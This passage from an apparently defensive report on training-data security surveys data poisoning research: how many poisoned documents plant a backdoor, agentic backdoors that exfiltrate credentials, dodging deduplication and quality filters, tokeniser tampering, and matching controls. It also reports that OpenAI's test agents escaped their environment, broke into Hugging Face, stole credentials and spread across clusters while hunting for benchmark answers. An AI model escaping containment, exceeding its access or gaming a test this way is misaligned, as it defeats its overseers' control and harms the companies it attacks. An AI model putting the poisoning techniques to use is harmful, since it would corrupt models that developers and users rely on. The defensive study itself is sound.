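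The evidence that the Pravda network affects chatbots' answers is weaker still. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. In the paper's own test, which used 13 prompts repeatedly on four chatbots, only 5% of the 416 answers supported disinformation. 8% cited a Pravda site, almost always in response to obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered. The test was small, and more than a third of its prompts came from NewsGuard, but it suggests that the 33% figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

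Neither result shows that the network changed a model's weights. The chatbots in the smaller test could search the web while answering, and NewsGuard wrote of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", in a passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). News coverage often confuses retrieved data with training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Pretraining takes far longer than that, so the chatbots almost certainly found the claim through search.

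Propaganda gets into training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered Common Crawl text. Their presence does not show that anyone published them to influence models, or that they have influenced any. Material from the Pravda network can also get in through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors steadily citing the network as a source.

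The people behind Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, say they want to damage AI models. They ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted text, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism cites a source who says some of them work for major US AI companies. Nobody has shown that the text reached a finished model. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, by default lists the poisoned pages in the file that sites use to ask crawlers to stay away, so only crawlers that ignore the request would collect them.

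Nightshade, a comparable tool developed at the University of Chicago for artists, subtly alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong concept. Its developers want to make training on unlicensed art more expensive. Hashes would not help a trainer detect the change, because the artist alters the picture before anyone lists it in a dataset.

### Choosing and limiting sources

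The obvious response to the Pravda network is to block known bad sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose training data excludes domains sanctioned under EU law, including the network's. The paper also filters Russian-language text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views on the war in Ukraine and on LGBT rights. It concedes that the model may miss social and cultural nuances found in places such as forums. It does not test how much propaganda the model still produces, so the benefit is unknown.

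A blocklist also misses a lot. In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders judged 2,183 search results in nine languages. Most of the pages that supported a Russian propaganda narrative were not on the blocklist, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Having language models read the pages worked better, but the best model scored only 0.73 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

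An allowlist is stricter because it admits only approved sites. It would exclude most of the Pravda network and most anonymous publishers, but also much of the variety that makes the web useful for training. The trainer would also have to recheck the list, since an approved domain can expire and change hands. And approving a site means trusting everyone who can write on it, which for Wikipedia or GitHub is a very large number of people.

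Trainers could instead limit how much any one domain contributes. This would help against a single site that publishes enormous amounts, but the Pravda network spreads its articles across many sites, averaging about 24,000 per site. A limit low enough to affect a typical Pravda site would remove nearly all of Wikipedia, unless the trainer exempted Wikipedia, which would again require an allowlist. Comments spread over thousands of sites would stay below any reasonable limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites, which would force an attacker to poison more sites. But the equivalent rule for text would favor a network that republishes the same article on 150 sites.

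Trainers could strip out comments before extracting the text, or give less weight to pages with open comment forms. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also suggests comparing crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier. That would catch many planted comments added at once, but it would also penalise every legitimate comment posted since the last crawl.

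## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes how an outsider could get comments into a training set. Until recently, most researchers would have guessed that a few hundred such comments couldn't change a model, because they thought of poisoned data as a percentage of the total.

### An attacker with 0.1% of the data

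*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. The study trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker supplied about 100 million tokens. Three of the four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the text in its prompt, which may be private, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and trained the model to favor certain products or false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas.

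The poisoned documents were formatted like conversations between a user and an assistant. An outsider would not know how the developer formats conversations in post-training, so the team copied the formats of five other models.

All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, partly on data that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The gibberish attack survived and in some models worked on every prompt that contained the trigger. The prompt-stealing attack also survived, and in models with more than a billion weights extracted more text than a handwritten attack on clean models. The false beliefs and product preferences lasted too. Only the attack on refusals failed. Its trigger often made the models produce nonsense but did not make them less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such complex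 behaviour.

The argument that poisoning 0.1% of the training data is practical is based on the share of English Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could poison. That share would be about 0.27% of the data used to train the original OLMo models. But poisoning that much would require well-timed edits across the whole encyclopedia, which is hardly realistic.

The gibberish attack needed much less poisoned data. It still survived post-training when only 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned. This experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because every model trained on the same amount of data.

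### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues separated the two by changing the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, training each setup three times for a total of 72 models.

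Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. The attack was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

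The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text gave it no noticeable protection.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each dataset those tokens make up, and how many such documents an attacker would need if poisoned text had to make up 0.1% of the tokens.

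| Dataset | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M model, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600M model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 7B model | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13B model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix (untested) | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern fairly well. Their lowest clearly effective dose was a million tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 that were enough here. Their next dose down was 100,000 tokens, less than the 168,000 in the 100 documents that failed. The agreement is only rough because the two teams used different documents and tested at different stages.

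Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. This took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

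A formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 results puts the attack success rate at roughly (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*β*, where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number poisoned. By this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 32 to about 37. The experiments needed more poisoned examples than this, so the formula is useful mainly for showing how little dataset size matters.

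The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number needed therefore varies between training setups, even for a single behaviour, and an outside attacker cannot choose the learning rate and usually will not know it.

### Why clean data does not dilute the poison

Nobody has fully explained why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows. One plausible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change how the model learns to respond to it from the poisoned documents.

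Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, so better learning may have offset some of the dilution of the poisoned data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-weight and 2-billion-weight models were about equally vulnerable when trained on half or double the data.

The number of separate training steps that include poison may also matter. A model processes examples in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. In the Pythia experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed when more of them were packed into each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large web dataset would normally land in different batches, which makes the attack more efficient.

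In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a very simple classifier when an attacker adds the trigger to a fraction *π* of one class and changes the labels of those examples. If the model can only reweight features it already has, the required strength grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/2) as *π* shrinks. If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, as modern networks can, the required strength grows only as *π*^(−1/4).

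If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, *π* becomes about 22 times smaller. The trigger would then have to be 4.7 times stronger in the first case but only 2.2 times stronger in the second. This makes the near-constant count less surprising, but the theory does not predict a constant count, because the attack still gets somewhat harder. Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on synthetic data and small image datasets, which are very different from language models.

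The poison rate does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and the length of training. A larger dataset therefore protects against general damage from a fixed number of bad documents, but apparently not against a backdoor. This helps the attacker, because a developer who monitors only overall quality is even less likely to notice the poisoning.

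### Harmful actions seem to need more

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, but most attackers would not find that very useful. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data, and two papers from 2026 suggest that they do.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concerns attacks on agents, models that run commands on a user's computer. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a malicious program when a trigger appears. The experiments used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then put through full, clean post-training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a company's name in a file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts, the middle model on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters,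 the largest model issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a widely used agent, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works in a single attempt.

The paper also tested the rare-string attack on the largest model with only 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish, but the malicious command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. With a dose 20 times larger, it appeared on 0.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise, but both are far below the 20% that a comparable run reached at the full 0.1%.

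In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a clearer threshold in fine-tuning. Their backdoored agent uploads the user's credentials once the date reaches a certain year, while its reply mentions only the work the user asked for. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. It became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

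Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the training data. Their evidence is narrower than that of Souly and colleagues, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. They also found that the share affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, many of them often enough for ordinary testing to catch. An attacker who adds a small amount of poison to someone else's large dataset would not have this problem.

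Near the threshold, attack success depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was almost identical, so a developer could not have spotted the successful attack by watching the loss.

These experiments also don't settle what happens in the largest models. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights, and the largest in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* had 4 billion. Developers also train on many more tokens than the rule of 20 per weight suggests. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 per weight. The near-constant count may well hold at that scale, but that is an extrapolation.

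### Misinformation without a trigger

Poisoned data can also shift a model's answers for all users. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a popular open training dataset, in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate with a language model.

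Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, according to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre. A hospital choosing a model therefore could not rely on those benchmarks to detect the poisoning. The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

Comparing these 2,000 articles with the 250 documents doesn't show that misinformation takes eight times as much poison as a backdoor, because the outcomes are too different. A backdoor makes a model reliably do something it would otherwise almost never do, while the vaccine articles made an existing kind of error somewhat more common. A larger dataset would also normally contain more accurate pages about vaccines to counter the false claims, so dilution may matter more here than it does for a backdoor.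 The experiments by Souly and colleagues all used triggers, so they don't show whether it does.

### What further training removes

Continued training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept pretraining their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the models gradually switched to German less often. How quickly this happened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain why. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

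Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Some freshly poisoned Pythia models switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further pretraining on clean data quickly removed the response to these similar phrases, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A tester guessing at triggers would then have needed a closer guess to find the backdoor.

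Souly and colleagues also ran a small imitation of safety training, in which the models learned to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites this work as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training, and their imitation of it weakened the backdoors. The test favoured the defender, however, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot target it as directly.

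Other backdoors have been much more persistent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack that used file paths succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studies data poisoning in models that write out their reasoning, reports a success rate of 81% before further training on clean data and 80% after it. In a different model, two rounds of preference training lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell from 63.8% to 51.2%.

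The way an attacker writes the poison may explain some of the disagreement. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares two kinds of poisoned document. One kind contains conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger, and the other looks like ordinary technical writing and states as fact that the trigger calls for the command. After all the post-training, models poisoned with the conversations produced the malicious command on 3.2% of prompts, while those poisoned with the technical documents produced it on 92.7%. The paper suggests that later training easily replaces a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. If that is right, a defence that removes one kind of poison may not remove another.

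### Corpus size as a defence

A large corpus is therefore not a sufficient control against poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that adding more web pages may even increase the risk, because it gives attackers more places to publish while the amount of poisoned data they need stays about the same. For each entry point, a team should estimate how many poisoned examples one attacker could supply. At the hospital software firm, a single labeller's 800 notes would exceed the 750 examples at which the credential-stealing backdoor began to take effect.

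If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a crawl and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. A filter with that success rate would be excellent for improving the average quality of the data, but the remaining documents might be enough for the attack to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers measure some of this directly by planting harmless backdoors at several doses during a real training run, then checking which ones remain at the end. This would show how a developer's own data, model size and post-training affect the dose needed, without relying on experiments with much smaller models. The result would apply only to behaviours about as easy to learn as the planted ones, so the test should include a behaviour harder to learn than producing gibberish.

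## Attacks on parsing, deduplication and quality filtering

Before training starts, a developer's software opens the collected files, shrinks images, removes duplicates, discards low-quality pages and converts text into tokens. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, so it matters how many get through these steps. Attackers can also target the software itself, because it handles unchecked files from strangers, often on machines that hold passwords for the developer's other systems.

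### Datasets that run code

Some datasets come with a loader, a small program that reads the files. Others come with a configuration file containing templates that the processing software fills in. Using a loader from an untrusted source means running untrusted code, and a badly designed template system will also run any code placed in a template.

In July 2026, an intruder used this kind of weakness to break into Hugging Face, whose servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described a malicious dataset that ran code on one of these servers by two routes, a remote-code loader and a template in the dataset's configuration. Over a weekend, the intruder stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines managed as one system).

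The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), corrects part of this account. Only the template ran code. The other route, a data file, made the server return the contents of files on its own disk, including secret tokens. According to Elastic, a security software company, the intruder had first tried to reach the cloud provider's internal information service, but the server's allowlist of web addresses blocked those attempts.

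Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access in the test environment, but they got out through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's solutions.

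OpenAI's later technical report describes what happened next. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day, one agent uploaded the dataset that exposed the server's files, and agents then used the template flaw to run their own commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of the dataset servers. A script on these servers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, the agents had administrative or machine-level access in several clusters. They also copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

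Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also checked published software packages and found them clean. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking benchmarks. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also modified a private source code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached production.

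Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

The agents were looking for test answers, and neither company reports that the agents poisoned any training data. But the case shows how much an attacker can gain from a single dataset upload, which requires only an ordinary user account. Other organisations run similar software. The trade publication cloudmagazin (2026) points to remote-code loaders and templates in the data pipeline tools Airflow and dbt, and in companies' own import programs.

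### Pictures that change when they shrink

Image models usually take pictures of a small, fixed size, so the pipeline shrinks most pictures first. An image-scaling attack makes a picture show one thing at full size and another after shrinking. *Decamouflage* (2020) gives the example of a picture that looks like a sheep to a person, while the model receives an image of a wolf.

The attacker starts with a harmless picture *S* and a hidden picture *T*, and searches for a slight change Δ such that *S* + Δ still looks like *S* but shrinks to something close to *T*. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this is possible because many scaling algorithms give some pixels far more weight than others. For example, if a program shrinks a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel picture to 100 × 100 by keeping one pixel from each 10 × 10 block, an attacker who changes only those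 pixels alters 1% of the original but controls the entire result.

To carry out an image-scaling attack, the attacker has to know the size to which images will be scaled and usually the scaling algorithm, both of which an open project may publish. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies the attack to training data, where it can hide poison from human reviewers. If an image shows a sheep at full size but a wolf once scaled down, a reviewer who sees the full-size image will approve the label "sheep", and the model will learn to call a wolf a sheep.

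A fairly simple remedy is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block and is available in several common image libraries. In the example, changing one pixel in 100 would then shift the result by at most 1% of the full brightness range, so the attacker would have to make changes that a person could see. Reviewers should also look at the shrunken picture, because the model will train on it.

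### What deduplication catches

Removing exact duplicates defends well against an attacker who posts the same text on thousands of pages. Ettinger and colleagues removed 66% of Olmo 3's filtered web documents just by finding identical ones. Near copies are harder to find because comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so pipelines commonly use MinHash as a shortcut.

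*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes using MinHash to find near-duplicate documents. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the software keeps the smallest number for each document. Every distinct run in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the documents' smallest numbers match only if they share that run, so the probability of a match is *s*.

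The software repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into *b* = 14 groups of *r* = 8. If two documents have the same eight numbers in at least one group, it treats them as duplicates. This is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which lets the software look up likely matches without comparing every pair.

All *r* numbers in a group agree with probability *s*^*r*, so the group fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*. All *b* groups fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, which makes the chance of at least one match

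1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, *s*^8 is about 0.1 and the chance of a match is 77%. At a similarity of 0.5, *s*^8 is 0.004 and the chance falls to 5%.

Other projects have used more hash functions. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which gives the same formula with the letters *r* and *b* swapped, describes a dataset whose developers used 450 groups of 20. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested 93 groups of 15 but chose a different method for its final datasets. The formula gives these chances of a match:

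| Similarity | FineWeb (14 groups of 8) | DataComp-LM test (93 groups of 15) | RefinedWeb (450 groups of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 96% | 99.5% |

None of these settings would remove many of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Each document began with a different piece of ordinary text and ended with random tokens, so any two would share almost nothing except the trigger. Even if two documents had a similarity of 0.1, FineWeb's settings would have only about a one in seven million chance of matching them.

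Documents written from a template face a greater risk of removal than 5%, because that figure applies to a single pair. FineWeb's software links matching documents into clusters and keeps one random document from each. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents, and two thirds of each comes from a shared template while the rest is unique. Any two have a similarity of 0.5, and by the same calculation the software would remove roughly 100 of the 250. The attacker could avoid most of this loss by shortening the template.

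Some pipelines then check the matches more carefully. Ettinger and colleagues calculated the exact similarity of matched documents, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also required their edit similarity to exceed 0.8. These checks keep legitimate pages from being removed by mistake, but they would also let through poisoned pages that share only part of their text.

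Near copies can also survive because the software never compares them. Ettinger and colleagues split their documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each separately, so one copy could remain in each part. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each of 96 crawls separately, so a poisoned page that stayed online for years could enter the dataset many times.

They did this because deduplicating all the crawls together removed as much as 90% of the oldest ones and, in one old crawl, left worse text than it removed. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls. A developer who deduplicated more aggressively to stop poison might therefore end up with a worse model.

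An attacker might use deduplication to remove a page. If someone publishes nine slightly altered copies of an article and FineWeb groups all ten versions into one cluster, the original has a one in ten chance of being kept. This follows from the design, but none of these papers reports such an attack.

### Writing for the filter

Learned filters supplement or replace fixed rules about features such as symbols and repetition. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running it on the whole web would have cost too much, so a much smaller model was trained to predict its ratings. The smaller model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so text beyond that limit doesn't affect a page's score unless the developer splits up long pages.

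Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could change whether a page passes a quality filter. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three filters. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the pages rose from a score of 2 or below to the passing score of 3.

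The effect could be larger in a real attack, because the experiment used only one rewrite of each page and the rewrites were not designed to fool a particular filter. An attacker could download a public filter, test many versions of a page and publish only those that pass.

Part of the problem comes from the large model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and the raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

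### Tests on real poison

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran the output of real anti-AI tools through copies of four public filtering pipelines. One tool was Poison Fountain, which serves corrupted code as well as text. Three annotators checked 322 of its documents and found false facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68%.

The filtering pipeline built for StarCoder2, a family of code models, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, close to the 95.0% it accepted of ordinary programs from GitHub. It also removed few of the defects. Annotators had found defects in 66.5% of the programs they checked, and in 65.2% of those that passed the filters. The programs would have to be in public repositories to enter a code dataset this way, but a tool for putting them there already exists.

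The results for text depended heavily on the pipeline:

| Material | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages (web version) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The pipeline for DCLM-baseline, the dataset from the DataComp-LM project, rejected genuine documentation as thoroughly as Poison Fountain text, even though it looks safest here. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which doesn't test whether text is true. On its own, DCLM-baseline's learned filter passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

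Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Its text is mostly nonsense, and the pipelines removed nearly all of it. However, small changes in format can greatly affect how many pages a pipeline accepts. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt another tarpit, FineWeb's pipeline accepted 91.9% of its pages, but only 16.4% without the full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

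The team also searched real collections for these tools' output. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain and 495 from a Nepenthes maze. Deduplication would remove only 16 of the 525 pages captured from the two tools, because both keep generating new text. FineWeb ends in mid-2025, before Common Crawl captured any Poison Fountain documents, but it contains one older Nepenthes page. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on any of this material, so they do not show what harm it would do.

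They also tested poison from three published attacks that had changed models' behaviour. In every comparison, the poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean originals. A filter for unusual wording caught some reviews that contained a rare trigger word, but none of the three text pipelines includes such a filter.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) ran an NVIDIA quality filter on its own poisoned documents, and the filter labelled every one low quality. This seems to contradict the results above, but the paper made no effort to disguise the poison. Quality filters can catch strange-looking text, but they are poor at catching normal-looking text that is wrong.

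The same difference appears when developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, rewriting removed poison meant to produce gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. Poison in comments is also harder to filter out, because filters score the whole page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the study did not consider significant. Adding deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived.

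Using a better model to check facts may not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

### Corrupted filters and tokenisers

An attacker who can change a filter can also make it discard good data. The attacker can alter the filter's weights or passing score, or poison its training examples. Carlini and colleagues did the latter with an image safety filter. A similar attack on a text filter could remove accurate pages about a vaccine or a political event, so that false pages make up a larger share of the remaining data on that topic.

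An attack that makes filters discard extra documents would be hard to notice because filters normally reject so much. Discarding another million documents would raise Olmo 3's overall rejection rate by only 0.0004 percentage points.

Filters can also remove wanted data without any attack. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the FineWeb-Edu filter strongly favours some subjects, such as science, over others. A developer building a model for a subject the filter rates poorly may lose much of the relevant text. This bias would also make any extra removals caused by an attacker harder to detect.

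The tokeniser, which also converts the model's output back into text, usually comes as a separate file. Divyanshu (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Tampering* that changing one entry in this file could change commands and web addresses in a model's output. The weights stayed the same, so checking them would not reveal the change. Fine-tuning normally keeps the existing tokeniser, so fine-tuned models inherit the altered entry.

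NVIDIA notes that the attacker could change either the online copy of the file or one saved on the developer's machine. Tampering can also change how input text is converted to tokens. If this happens before training, the model learns from the wrong tokens, and restoring the original file later would not undo what it learned. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a related attack on developers who transfer one model's vocabulary to another. A malicious entry in the donor's vocabulary can make the receiving model produce text the attacker chose.

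### Controls

Software that opens outside files should run in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that holds no credentials that work elsewhere. At Hugging Face, secrets on a dataset server helped turn a problem with one file into an intrusion across several clusters. The sandbox should also have very limited network access. cloudmagazin recommends allowlists and tightly restricted outgoing traffic, but an allowlist that included the dataset hub would not have blocked the agents' commands, because they came from a dataset on that hub. A sandbox with no internet connection, a copy of the input and one place to write its output is safer.

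Trainers should also prefer formats that contain only data and refuse datasets that need their own loading code. The format must also not allow references to other files, since the file that exposed Hugging Face's secrets did so through such a reference, without running code. The hospital software firm could accept its customers' notes as plain text and convert them on a machine that holds no other patients' records.

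Developers should record the exact version of every filter, passing score, blocklist and tokeniser used to produce each dataset, along with a checksum for each file. They can then detect later tampering and rerun an old version for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also suggest watching for announcements of poisoning tools, because people had posted on Reddit the addresses of all three sources that the researchers found in Common Crawl.

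Finally, developers should read samples of what the filters reject. A purely random sample is a poor way to find a targeted attack. If an attacker removed one million pages from a collection the size of Olmo 3's, a random sample of 10,000 rejected pages would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. Developers should instead sample separately by subject and website, and compare acceptance rates for each whenever a filter changes.

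## Model files that run code when they are loaded

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with a dataset whose template ran code on the server that processed it. Loading a model file can run code too. In the hospital software firm's table, the machine that loads the downloaded base model can also read patients' notes, so a malicious model file could copy the notes before fine-tuning starts.

### What a model download contains

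Most of a model download is weights, stored as tensors, which are large grids of numbers. To use them, the software also needs the architecture (the calculations that turn inputs into outputs), the tokeniser and usually a chat template, which is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some formats store all of this in one file, while others store only the weights, so the user has to get the rest elsewhere.

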